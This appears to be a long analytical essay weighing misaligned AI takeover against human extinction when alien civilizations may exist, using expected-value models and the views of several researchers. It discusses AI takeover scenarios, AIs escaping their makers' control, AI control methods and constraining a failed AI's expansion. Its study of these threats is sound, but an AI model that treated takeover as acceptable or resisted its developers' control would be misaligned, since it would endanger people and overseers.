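*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the assumptions behind the idea. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some shared sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must also give others a reason to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. The essay argues that alien minds are unlikely to converge so neatly, since intelligence on Earth already takes very different forms in octopuses, dolphins and people. It also argues that a rule is domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger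 party can easily impose it. A weaker party would have prudential reasons to obey such a rule but perhaps no moral ones.

The essay suggests that if there are norms, they might include avoiding irreversible destruction, reducing extreme suffering and giving some weight to every being that matters morally. They might even require humanity not to contaminate or colonize a moon with simple life on it. Following these norms would protect many of the worlds in an AI's path, but they are guesses about what cooperative civilizations would want, and an AI could not confirm them by reasoning alone.

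The same research project has begun to test how language models respond to the idea. A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, describes giving models Bostrom's paper and asking them to choose among human welfare, less suffering and cosmic norms. According to early results in the first essay, different families of models tend to give different answers, and they keep returning to human concerns even when written principles favor other priorities. These answers show how models respond to a text, which may be very different from how a superintelligence would treat a living planet.

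Enforcement is the hardest part. A neighbour at the border could not easily see what had happened to a young species deep inside the AI's territory, and might find out a billion years after the species had died. Beings simulating the whole world could see everything, so the possibility of being in a simulation would give a selfish AI its best reason to behave well. An AI confident that it was not in a simulation, and that no stronger civilization would ever check, would have little to fear from the host.

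## How good alien-run regions would be

Other civilizations might settle most of V in Earth's absence, but those regions could be worth very little if the settlers built cruel societies or lost control to their own AIs. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* pointed out that the less people value alien settlement relative to human settlement, the smaller the advantage of preventing an AI takeover over preventing extinction.

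### What aliens want and who is in charge

Estimating a, the average value of alien-settled space per unit of volume, requires two guesses: how good a region would be if aliens ran it as they wished, and how often their own AIs would end up running it instead. If q is the share of alien-settled volume held by AIs that escaped their makers' control, then

a = (1 − q) · (value under aliens) + q · (value under their AIs)

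For example, suppose that h, the value of an aligned Earth civilization, is 1. Suppose also that aliens who keep control produce an average value of 0.6 per unit of volume, escaped AIs produce none, and q is one third. Then a is 2/3 × 0.6, or 0.4. If the AIs' regions contained enough suffering to be worth −0.3 per unit of volume, a would fall to 0.3.

Because q is a share of volume, it can differ from the share of civilizations that lose control. Suppose 100 civilizations reach humanity's stage, AIs overthrow 40 of them, and all territories are equally large. If half of those AIs break down or stay at home, and all 60 surviving species expand, AIs hold 20 of the 80 territories, and q is 25%. If instead all 40 AIs expand and only 40 of the surviving species want to, q is 50%.

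### The case that humanity is ordinary

Riché (2025) makes the fullest argument for a high value of *a*, in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* and the essays that followed it. His similarity hypothesis is that other civilizations' expansions would produce about as much value per unit of resources as an expansion from Earth would. He guesses 95–99% as much, and calls the figure speculative.

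One of Riché's two arguments is that nobody can distinguish humanity from the average civilization in the ways that matter. To show that humanity's expansion would be unusually good or bad, we would have to know how a species' history affects its values, how those values affect the AI it builds, and what that AI does over billions of years. Without this knowledge, Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that humanity is a typical civilization.

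He also argues that selection allows little variety among the civilizations that expand. He describes a series of competitions in which the winners take nearly everything. Life based on carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner than other chemistries. Planets must be large enough to hold an atmosphere but not so large that the air blocks the light. The first highly intelligent species on a planet tends to shut out later ones, and within that species, the regions, countries and companies that grow fastest have the most influence over the first powerful AIs. Evolution elsewhere would probably also attach pleasure to food and pain to injury. Any large society has to deal with members who benefit from cooperation without contributing, which favours norms of fairness and punishment.

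The figure of 95–99% compares averages that include the cases where AI takes over, on Earth and elsewhere, so it does not compare aliens with an aligned humanity. If h is 1, m is 0, and half of the possible expansions from Earth are misaligned, the average expansion from Earth is worth 0.5. Riché's guess then puts a at about 0.48 or 0.49, roughly half the value of an aligned expansion.

One reader asked Riché whether, on his view, building and releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting other civilizations take over. He answered that humanity and alien civilizations are draws from one distribution because each still has some chance of aligning its AI, whereas a misaligned AI has already failed. That chance gives a civilization some expected value even if most civilizations fail, and a misaligned AI, with no such chance left, has none.

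### How much of the similarity is ignorance

Riché's uncertainty ranges are much wider than 95–99%. He gives a 50% chance that others would produce 0.90 to 1.05 times as much value as humanity, and an 80% chance that they would produce 0.25 to 2 times as much.

Even if no two civilizations are alike, someone who doesn't know how humanity compares with the others may expect aliens to produce as much value as humanity on average. Suppose aliens would produce half as much value as humanity if humans are unusually kind, the same amount if humans are ordinary, and one and a half times as much if humans are unusually cruel. Someone who finds the three equally likely will estimate that aliens produce as much as humanity. If good evidence then ruled out unusual cruelty, the estimate would fall to 75% of humanity's value. Such an estimate is still usable in an expected value calculation, but one discovery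 could change it a great deal.

The selection argument is different because it gives a positive reason to expect resemblance. It is most convincing for the abilities an expansion requires, such as planning, toolmaking and cooperation in large groups. But much of a region's value might depend on traits that this selection hardly affects, such as whether its inhabitants feel anything and how they treat those who cannot fight back. On Earth, countries with similar technology and economic incentives have treated their minorities and neighbours very differently.

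The starting assumption that humanity is a random draw also fails if people judge the result by human values, because humanity is then the source of the standard. Your taste in furniture may be no better than a stranger's, but you would still rather live in a house you furnished yourself. Riché answers that an impartial person who values something only because humans value it should give equal weight to whatever aliens value. This restores the symmetry between humans and aliens for anyone who accepts such strict impartiality, but many people would not.

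Another critic called the hypothesis implausible because people have some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. Riché replied, fairly, that he was comparing the expected value of the two futures, not how much anyone could improve them. This led to a further objection. If people could raise the value of Earth's future from V to V+ by working on it, or let it sink to V−, it is unclear which of the three values the alien future should match, and choosing V seems arbitrary. Riché thought this hardly mattered as long as the three differ by less than about 1%, but granted that the gap could be large for someone choosing the values of the first superintelligence. Comparing a takeover with an aligned future means measuring that gap, so one should estimate h and a separately rather than infer one from the other.

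### Soares's ranking

Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, expects large differences where Riché expects similarity. He thinks an aligned superintelligence serving human values would do far better than a random alien species, which would in turn do far better than a misaligned AI from Earth. His colleague Rob Bensinger asked him for rough odds on seven kinds of outcome. For an aligned superintelligence built by humans, he put nearly all the weight on the best outcome. The table converts his odds for the other two cases into percentages. The alien figures assume the aliens have already solved their own alignment problem, so they measure only the value under aliens, before accounting for q.

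| Outcome for the region | What it means | Aliens in control | Misaligned AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the best achievable value | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Weak utopia | Worse, but as good as splendid civilizations of ordinary humans | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Pretty good | As good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% | Under 0.5% |
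| Mediocre, with consciousness | No worse than empty space | 22% | 10% |
| Mediocre, with little or no consciousness | No worse than empty space | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

These are guesses. Soares calls them very rough and unstable, and says that he might revise them after a few more minutes' thought.

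The value of a depends on both the odds and how much worse a pretty good region is than a strong utopia. Suppose a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.75, a pretty good region 0.5, a mediocre region 0 and a weak dystopia −0.5. Alien control is then worth about 0.21 on average. But Soares thinks the best futures may be orders of magnitude better than others. If a weak utopia is instead worth 0.1, a pretty good region 0.01 and a weak dystopia −0.01, alien control is worth only about 0.016, and more than two thirds of that comes from the 1% chance of a strong utopia. If q is one third and alien AIs produce nothing of value, a is 0.14 on the first scale and 0.01 on the second.

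Soares ranks human values above alien ones mainly because he thinks a good future has to satisfy many separate demands at once, and a species with a different history would be unlikely to share them all. He thinks this holds even for people who want a universe full of strange and varied beings, since that desire is itself a human trait that aliens may lack. He also suspects that consciousness is an accident of human evolution. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at only one to two or one to three, and allows a one-in-four chance that his thinking on this contains a huge mistake. He adds that people might still value an unconscious civilization for its history and culture, but leaves that question open.

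Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped them too. Their ancestors had to reproduce, and many probably had to live in groups, as humans did. Developers train an AI to be capable, which is less likely to produce affection or curiosity. He expects hardly any misaligned AIs to be conscious. A shared evolutionary history can also make things worse, because a creature that understands pain and enjoys inflicting it could create a far worse region than one indifferent to feelings. Soares thinks such aliens are fairly rare, though he admits that humans provide a precedent.

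One reason to doubt this last part of the ranking is that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which no alien has read. A misaligned AI from Earth might therefore keep some recognizably human interests, though it might also be able to describe such interests fluently without caring about them.

Soares and Riché disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Soares compares aliens in control with humans in control, while Riché averages over humanity's success and failure in keeping control. If humanity has only a 10% chance of keeping control and a misaligned AI produces nothing, the average expansion from Earth is worth 0.1. On the first scale above, Soares's odds put a at 0.14, so aliens would do better than Earth on average even though human values are much better than theirs. On the second scale, aliens would do about ten times worse than Earth on average.

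### Which values end up with the most space

Because a is an average over volume, the civilizations that take the most space count the most. Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, thinks we can learn something about their values by reasoning, much as others have modelled how fast they spread. He argues that some values favour expansion more than others. If so, the civilizations that hold most of the space will tend to have the values that favour expansion.

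The selection could happen both between civilizations and within them. Civilizations eager to expand would end up with more territory than reluctant ones, and the factions keenest to expand within a civilization would gain the most resources and pass on their outlook. Hanson suggested in 1998 that settlers at the front of a long expansion would come to value mainly whatever kept them there. Buhler expects selection within civilizations to have much more effect than selection between them, unless a civilization fixes its values early, for instance by handing control to an AI whose goals never change.

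Competition could lower a. Settlers who stopped to protect living planets, or who worried about the suffering of the minds running their machines, might lose ground to those who did neither. If the most advanced technology required programs that suffer, a civilization that refused to run them would fall behind unless it found an alternative.

Carl Shulman had already given a reason to expect a weaker effect, which is that beings who want as many happy lives as possible have nearly as much reason to grab resources quickly as beings who want only to spread. They can expand first and build the happy lives later. Physics also limits the advantage of being ruthless. A civilization that took more care, and so expanded at 79% of the speed of light instead of 80%, would cover only about 4% less volume in a given time if no one got in its way. Selection between civilizations therefore mostly removes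 those that do not want to expand at all. Competition within a civilization could matter more, because it might go on for millions of years and small advantages would accumulate.

Fast expansion would also reveal little about what a civilization ultimately wants. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that instrumental convergence applies to advanced alien civilizations too.

The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its mistakes, because a society with fixed ideas accumulates errors until it meets a problem it cannot solve. If he is right, aliens who expand successfully for billions of years would be open societies, and correcting errors would improve their morals as well as their science. They would either care about suffering or have a good explanation of why reducing it is not the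 best thing to do.

The step from science to morals is weak. A society might welcome criticism of its engine designs but punish criticism of how it treats its servants. If Soares is right that mature civilizations reach a technological ceiling, a dogmatic society could also stop learning once it had nothing useful left to discover, and still keep its territory. An AI could also correct its beliefs about the world forever without revising its goals. If error correction did improve goals, it should improve those of misaligned AIs too, which would shrink the difference between aliens and their AIs.

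### If there is a moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If advanced minds tend to discover these truths and act on them, aliens should do the same, so a could be close to h. A misaligned AI might also discover and act on them, which would raise m.

Tomasik doubts that intelligence would lead to good behaviour in this way. He thinks that Occam's razor counts against the existence of a moral truth, and that a superintelligence would have no particular reason to care about one even if it existed. He notes that many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

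If values instead depend on accidents of biology and culture, a falls. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, argues for this reason that people should prefer human settlement of space to settlement by another civilization. What people would want after careful reflection probably depends on the human brain and human culture, so it should overlap more with what humanity's descendants want than with what aliens want. This overlap is important because future agents will have powerful tools for getting what they want. Riché accepts that his hypothesis could fail for someone who cares only about their own precise values and expects humanity to align its AI with those values.

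Even a modest chance of moral convergence can account for most of the estimated value of alien control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a moral truth exists and that aliens would find and follow it. Alien control is worth 1 in that case and 0.05 otherwise. The expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 20% case. This calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same under both views of morality, which philosophers dispute.

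Convergence could also happen without a moral truth. Concern for strangers may be a by-product of cooperation and trade, which many species would need to build a technological society. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché quotes, suggests that impartial concern for others may instead be largely a product of particular human cultures. But he adds that these cultures may have arisen from economic pressures that would also occur elsewhere. With only one species to study, nobody can tell how much of its morality was due to luck.

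### When alien settlement would be worse than nothing

A region with more happiness than suffering can still have negative value for someone who gives suffering extra weight. If it contains 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, it is worth 9 when both count equally, and −10 when suffering counts 20 times as much. Such a person could prefer an empty galaxy to almost any settled one, and would not think the aliens' eventual arrival made human extinction any less bad.

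Tomasik, who counts only suffering, thinks there is about a 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Much of his reasoning applies to any settlers, including aliens. Life on planets uses a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off, and a civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more minds. Even if it rescued every suffering wild animal it found, it could easily create more suffering than it ended, in simulations or in programs that learn through something like pain.

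He thinks it plausible that humans are more compassionate than the average civilization. They seem much more empathetic than most animals, perhaps because of parental care and trade, though any technological species might share some of these causes. He also points out that people naturally prefer the morals they grew up with. But minds designed by humans would be more like human minds, so more of them might feel what people recognize as suffering. A less compassionate species might cause less of this suffering if its machines were less like human minds.

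Tomasik's formula for the harm of alien settlement has the same form as the formula for a:

H · Q + (−1) · (1 − Q)

If a region run by random aliens has a value of −1, and there is a one-half chance that a rogue AI takes control instead, the expected value of alien settlement depends on how much suffering the AI causes. It is −0.5 if the AI causes none (a value of 0), and −2 if the region's value under the AI is −3. A higher chance of AI takeover therefore raises the expected value in the first case and lowers it in the second. Tomasik would expect most rogue AIs to cause some suffering, because even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would run experiments and need many intelligent workers, some of which might suffer. An AI whose goal was to minimize something, such as deaths, might cause less suffering than a humane civilization would.

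Brauner and Grosse-Holz prefer human settlers, but this leaves the question open for people with these concerns. DiGiovanni weighs humanity's growing moral concern for outsiders against the spread of factory farming, the genocides of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and a level of planned aggression unusual among primates. He also notes that beings with values entirely unrelated to human ones would tend to create less of both what people consider good and what they consider bad.

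A species that cooperates well enough to cross space might therefore be gentler than humans. In a passage that Riché quotes, Tomasik replies that a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through fierce loyalty only to its own group.

### If takeover is likely here, it is probably likely elsewhere

Many of the facts that determine whether humanity keeps control of its AI are not specific to Earth. If it is very hard for humans to give a powerful mind the goals they intend, it is probably hard for alien civilizations too. An AI takeover on Earth would therefore be evidence that q is high.

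Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 10% of civilizations fail, or hard, in which case 90% do. Suppose also that every civilization or its AI expands, that aliens in control are worth 0.6, and that escaped AIs are worth nothing. What happens on Earth would then change the estimate of a:

| What happens on Earth | Chance that alignment is hard | q | a |
|---|---|---|---|
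| A pandemic ends humanity before anyone builds such an AI | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| A misaligned AI takes over | 90% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Humanity keeps control of its AI | 10% | 18% | 0.49 |

The second row applies to the question of whether it would be better for a misaligned AI to die with humanity than to expand. Most of the galaxies it would take from others would otherwise have gone to other misaligned AIs.

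The link matters less for Riché's comparison. If aliens fail exactly as often as humanity does, and escaped AIs produce nothing, the failure rate lowers both averages by the same factor. In this example, aliens would produce 60% as much as Earth whether AI was safe or extremely dangerous. Reaching Riché's 95–99% would require aliens who keep control to do nearly as well on average as humans who keep control.

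Soares is pessimistic about humanity's chances, yet his "wild" guess is that only a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He considers alignment hard but not impossibly hard, and he expects a fair number of species to be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they face the problem. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have no rival companies or countries and no need to rush. In a separate scenario where humans never build superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower them and a 30% chance that an alien-built AI does, so AI accounts for three eighths of the total chance of defeat.

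Even Soares's guess of one third is based partly on humanity, since he writes in a footnote to the essay that he would be inclined to go lower if the only evolved species anyone has observed did not seem so determined to destroy itself. It is also unclear how unusual humanity's haste is. If Riché is right that the species, countries and companies that move fastest have the most influence over the first powerful AIs, many of the civilizations that expand will have rushed too, and q will be closer to humanity's chance of failure than Soares supposes.

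## Comparing takeover, extinction and an aligned future

This example assumes that an aligned Earth civilization would be worth 1 per unit of volume (h = 1) and that a misaligned AI would fill the same space with things that are neither good nor bad (m = 0). Finnveden's main estimate of the recovered share, f, is 0.64. The example sets the value of alien-run space, a, at 0.5, which is close to Riché's guess and well above the value implied by Soares's odds.

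An aligned expansion is then worth 1 per unit of V, extinction without expansion is worth 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, and a takeover with expansion is worth 0. Extinction therefore loses 68% of the aligned future's value, while a takeover loses all of it. The average V in Finnveden's simulations is about 500 million galaxies, so the difference between extinction and takeover equals the value an aligned civilization would create in about 160 million galaxies.

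The table starts from these inputs and then changes one at a time:

| f | a | m | Lost in a takeover | Lost in extinction | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | Takeover |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | Takeover, barely |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | Takeover |
| 0.64 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | Takeover, barely |
| 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | Takeover |
| 0.64 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.32 | Extinction |
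| 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | Extinction |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.68 | Takeover |

A takeover is worse than extinction whenever f·a is greater than m. With f at 0.64 and a at 0.5, the AI would have to create at least 32% as much value as an aligned civilization for a takeover to be no worse than extinction.

A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* did a similar calculation with Finnveden's rounded figure of 70%. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's galaxies are worth no more than empty ones, preventing a takeover is about three times as valuable as preventing extinction. If alien settlement is worth half as much, the factor falls to about 1.5. Both figures assume that humanity goes on to an aligned expansion after avoiding the disaster.

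Another commenter on the same post argued that evidential cooperation might make the conclusion hold even for someone who sees little value in alien societies. If people on Earth try hard to prevent disasters that would take space from others, that is some evidence that others are doing the same for civilizations with human-like values. This would give people a reason to act as if *a* were higher than it is, but only if they accept this unusual kind of reasoning.

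### What neighbours change

Neighbouring alien civilizations greatly reduce what an expansion from Earth can gain, but by the same factor whether an aligned civilization or a misaligned AI is expanding.

| | No neighbours | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| V | 10 billion galaxies | 500 million galaxies |
| f | 0 | 0.64 |
| Lost in a takeover | 10 billion galaxies' worth | 500 million galaxies' worth |
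| Lost in extinction | 10 billion galaxies' worth | 340 million galaxies' worth |

Takeover and extinction are equally bad if there are no neighbours. Neighbours make both losses far smaller, but they reduce the loss from extinction more. The ratio between an aligned and a misaligned expansion is still h to m, because V multiplies both. Someone who learns that aliens are common therefore has a reason to care less about distant galaxies relative to problems on Earth but, when comparing long-term outcomes, to care more about alignment relative to survival alone.

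How much more depends on f·a. In the debate week's live discussion, which appears in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that aliens would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed, but said the reduction could be larger if intelligent life proved much more common than he thought, or if another intelligent species would soon appear on Earth. A tenfold reduction would require f·a to be 0.9. If f·a is 0.32, the value falls by about a third.

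### Tabarrok's argument

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made the best-known version of the argument that aliens make human survival less important. In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022), he addressed people who think that future lives matter as much as present ones and that animal and alien lives count too, views he associated with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys humanity's whole future. Tabarrok answered that if aliens would fill the galaxy anyway, killing the last 1% adds little to the loss. He thought finding even single-celled life on a nearby planet would support this conclusion, because it would suggest that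 civilizations are common.

Tabarrok also concluded that people should give up a lot of possible progress to avoid extinction if it would leave the universe empty, but can take more risks if someone else would fill the gap. He thought this made AI and biotechnology look better.

Tabarrok's case sets f and a to 1 in the simple model. Extinction then loses nothing in the long run, but a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value loses everything. His argument therefore makes a gamble on biotechnology look safer, but not a gamble on AI, unless a misaligned AI would not expand into space. Two commenters made much the same objection. Greg Colbourn wrote that a misaligned AI endangers everything its expansion could reach, including the aliens, and Ryan Carey pointed out that an AI could kill them. Carey added that the probability that aliens exist is at most 50%.

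William Kiely defended Parfit's comparison. He argued that even if aliens were only a few light years away, humanity could soon create far more value in the solar system alone than it creates on Earth today. A rough calculation supports him. A war that killed 8 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years would destroy about 3 × 10¹¹ years of life. If aliens arrived only 1,000 years after human extinction, and 10 billion people could have lived in the solar system throughout that time, extinction would also prevent 10¹³ years of life, about 30 times as many. In the grabby aliens model, aliens would take at least several hundred million years to arrive.

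However, Charlie Guthmann replied to Kiely that people trying to help the long-term future could work on preventing futures full of suffering instead of preventing extinction. If aliens make extinction a tenth as bad, that could change which work is best, even though extinction would still be an enormous loss.

Other commenters disagreed about a, mainly over whether aliens would come to share human values. The commenter Linch argued that even a 20% chance that the right values are peculiar to humans is enough to favour a human future, other things being equal.

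Linch is right about which future to prefer, but how much better it is also matters. If aliens do as well as humans with 80% probability and create nothing of value otherwise, a is 0.8. If f is 0.64, extinction then loses about half of the aligned future's value, much less than it would lose if nobody else existed.

### Greenblatt's ranking

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged one kind of AI takeover that most people survive to be somewhat worse, from a purely long-term perspective, than the end of all life on Earth. He made this argument in a 5 March 2025 comment on Tremlett (2025), *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate week. In his scenario, the misaligned AIs' own goals have almost no value, but they keep most humans alive out of slight kindness and because of deals with distant agents. He reasoned that aliens, or misaligned AIs built by them, had about a 50% chance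 of being able to settle most of the region, and that they would share human preferences substantially more than Earth's AIs would.

His original comment ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

1. control by an enlightened human society that shares his moral outlook
2. human control about as democratic as today's
3. a human dictator
4. human extinction that spares other primates, which might produce a new civilization in 10 to 100 million years
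5. the end of all life on Earth, with no AI left behind
6. a misaligned AI takeover
7. the end of all life on Earth in a universe without aliens
8. various futures with vast amounts of suffering

Greenblatt thinks a takeover would be worse than the end of life on Earth if aliens may come, but better if nobody will. In the model's terms, m is slightly positive but lower than f·a in Greenblatt's view.

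Greenblatt's 50% is a probability, so it does not translate directly into f. In the earlier example with two possible universes, a 50% chance of having neighbours gave an f of 5% without copy-weighting and 83% with it. His ranking is therefore easier to defend if one accepts copy-weighting. If f is 5%, even a small positive m would reverse the ranking.

### Which input matters most?

People who reject both SIA and copy-weighting may think f is only a few per cent. In that case, takeover and extinction are about equally bad if m is zero, and no plausible positive value of a makes much difference. For people who accept either one, f is probably between 0.6 and 0.9, and the value of a matters more than where f falls in that range. With f fixed at 0.64, raising a from 0.01 to 1 raises f·a from 0.006 to 0.64. With a fixed at 0.5, raising f from 0.64 to 0.9 raises f·a only from 0.32 to 0.45.

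A change in m affects the result even more than an equal change in a, because the AI fills all of V while aliens fill only part of it. Researchers disagree on whether m is positive. Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that misaligned AIs might create something of value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have suggested that they might create something worse than nothing. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares expects a "valueless wasteland", which would put m near zero. An error in that estimate, in either direction, could easily matter more than whether f is 64% or 84%.

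If a is negative, alien settlement makes extinction worse. For example, if a is −0.5 and f is 0.64, extinction scores −0.32. A takeover by an AI that fills V with worthless machinery scores higher, because it keeps the aliens out.

Setting a below zero while leaving m at zero needs a good reason. Someone who expects terrible suffering in alien regions because large economies run many minds that can suffer should expect some of the same suffering under a misaligned AI. If a and m are both −0.5, a takeover scores −0.5 and extinction scores −0.32, so the takeover is worse again. When a and m are equal and negative, a takeover is worse for any f below 1, because the AI fills space that would otherwise have stayed empty. When they are equal and positive, extinction is worse for the same reason.

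### Where would extra effort do the most good?

Ranking outcomes does not show which disasters people should work on, because some probabilities are easier to change than others. The last essay in Riché's series compares four idealized uses of effort using the formula introduced in the first section:

U = S·A + (1 − S)·C

As before, S is the chance that anything from Earth expands, A is the chance that such an expansion is aligned, C is what aliens would produce otherwise, and a misaligned expansion counts as zero. Riché assumes that an aligned civilization always expands and that a misaligned AI does so half the time. Humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI in his optimistic scenario and a 1% chance in his pessimistic one.

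He sets C at 0.75 × A, meaning aliens would produce 75% as much as the average expansion from Earth. The 0.75 combines a recovered share of 84% with a guess that other civilizations would do 90% as well as Earth with the same resources. He also tries a C of zero for comparison.

For an equal change in probability, the gains are:

- preventing pandemics and nuclear war, which raises S: A − C
- making a misaligned AI less likely to expand: C
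- making an expansion more likely to be aligned, which raises A: 1
- splitting the effort equally between S and A: (A − C + 1) / 2

Riché thinks that most current AI safety work tries to make an aligned expansion more likely by preventing both extinction and misalignment.

Riché then adjusts for difficulty. He assumes that the same effort shifts the log-odds of any probability equally, so a probability p moves in proportion to p(1 − p). This makes a probability near 50% much easier to move than one near 1%. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best option in its column:

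| Aim of the effort | Optimistic, C = 0 | Optimistic, C = 0.75A | Pessimistic, C = 0 | Pessimistic, C = 0.75A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |
| Making an expansion more likely to be aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting effort between S and A | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

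Alignment ranks highest in every column. Counting alien civilizations cuts the long-term value of preventing pandemics and nuclear war by three quarters, and makes it worthwhile to limit what a misaligned AI does. The exact percentages depend on Riché's choice to put the interventions on a common scale before adjusting for difficulty. Without that rescaling, keeping a misaligned AI from expanding would be worth about 38% as much as alignment in both scenarios.

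The most important assumption is that aliens fail at alignment as often as humans do. This is why C falls with A in the pessimistic scenario, and why preventing extinction always has some value in his model, since A − 0.75A cannot be negative.

Suppose instead that humanity has only a 1% chance of aligning its AI but C stays at 0.32, as in the main example. A is then about 0.02, so making an expansion from Earth more likely lowers the expected value by 0.30 for each unit of probability. By Riché's method, keeping a misaligned AI from expanding would be about four times as valuable as alignment work. Soares's views are fairly close to this case, because he expects aliens to do better at alignment than humans. But if humanity is very likely to fail because alignment is hard for everyone, Riché's assumption is much closer to the truth.

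Riché also raises the possibility that some AI safety work, such as AI control, could do harm on balance. AI control methods aim to prevent an AI from causing a disaster even if it is misaligned. The earliest misaligned AIs might be able to kill everyone but not survive afterwards, so stopping them could prevent extinction and leave humanity alive to build a later AI that takes over and expands. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make control work harmful overall. Controlled AIs could help with alignment research, and catching an AI misbehaving could warn people before they built a more dangerous one.

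### Making a failed AI stay home

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. Developers could remove the preference later, once they had an AI that accepted correction. If alignment failed, the AI might take over Earth but leave the galaxies to others. Riché calls this kind of work Plan B.

The benefit of keeping an AI home depends on disputed inputs. In an exchange that Riché quotes, Ord said he thought it more likely that humanity is alone in the region it could affect. If so, f is zero and the restriction helps only if m is negative. If m is positive, the restriction prevents the AI from creating whatever value it would have created. If a is negative, the restriction may leave the galaxies to something worse than the AI. But if the AI's expansion would be worth nothing and alien societies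 would be good on average, the restriction can only help the galaxies, even if nobody knows how much.

The preference also seems unlikely to survive the failure it is meant to guard against. Riché quotes Finnveden's point that if AIs have disempowered humanity, people evidently did not have much control over the AIs' values. An AI that ignored its training about human life might ignore its training about space too. Riché hopes that partial control would be enough, since developers could train every AI toward the goals they would want it to have if alignment failed. Even then, the AI would need to avoid building successors without the preference. It would also have to refrain from sending out police probes to stop rivals, because the probes could close the galaxies to others without settling them.

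The restriction could also hold back an aligned civilization if developers could not remove it. In the main example, keeping a misaligned AI home gains 0.32, while keeping an aligned civilization home loses 0.68. To produce a net gain, the restriction would have to stop more than two misaligned expansions for every aligned one.

The worst danger of restricting an AI's expansion is to people on Earth. An AI with access to billions of galaxies could leave Earth to its inhabitants while giving up almost none of its resources. An AI that could use only Earth would have a much stronger reason to get rid of people, because it would have to take the land, energy and minerals they need. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill basically all humans within a century in only about a third of cases. If a restriction on expansion turned some of the other two thirds into extinction, billions of people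 would die for a benefit that depends on f, a and m.

Developers could reduce this danger by allowing the AI to use the rest of the solar system and forbidding only travel to other stars. It would then have the asteroids and nearly all the Sun's energy, so it would still give up little by sparing Earth. A measure that worked by making a failed AI more likely to destroy itself along with humanity would not protect people in this way, and no one should accept it as a way of saving galaxies for aliens.

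### Why the ranking does not justify causing extinction

In the main example, extinction scores 0.32 more than a takeover. If an expansion from Earth had less than a 32% chance of being aligned, extinction would also score higher than risking the expansion. These scores would not justify causing extinction, which would mean killing billions of people who had not agreed to die. The scores compare only how galaxies turn out, not whether killing those people would be permissible.

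Greenblatt later edited his comment to remove some text that people could easily misread out of context. He explained that he had not distinguished between ranking outcomes and deciding how to act within moral rules. Someone can think a natural disaster is less bad than a war and still have no right to cause the disaster to prevent the war.

The numbers also support extinction much less than they seem to. The 32% threshold treats a as fixed, but evidence that humanity will probably fail to align its AI is often evidence that aliens will fail too. Suppose every civilization has only a 10% chance of aligning its AI, escaped AIs create nothing of value, and aliens who keep control are worth 0.6. Then a is 0.06, and f·a is about 0.04. An expansion from Earth is worth 0.1 on average, so survival is better even within the model.

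Aligning the AI would gain the full 1, about three times as much as replacing a takeover with extinction. Extinction would also end any chance of discovering that the estimates were wrong. Soares, who thinks aliens would do much better with the galaxies than a misaligned AI, says people should not destroy themselves in the hope that aliens settle the region.

The ranking also depends on value growing in proportion to resources. In the symposium, MacAskill described an ideal society that fills only the solar system and lasts about five billion years. He compared the certainty of that society with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth twice as much, but he found choosing it problematic. Anyone who shares that reaction has reason to give much less weight to distant galaxies and more to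 the people in the solar system. On that view, a takeover that left most people alive could easily be better than extinction, whatever aliens would have done elsewhere.

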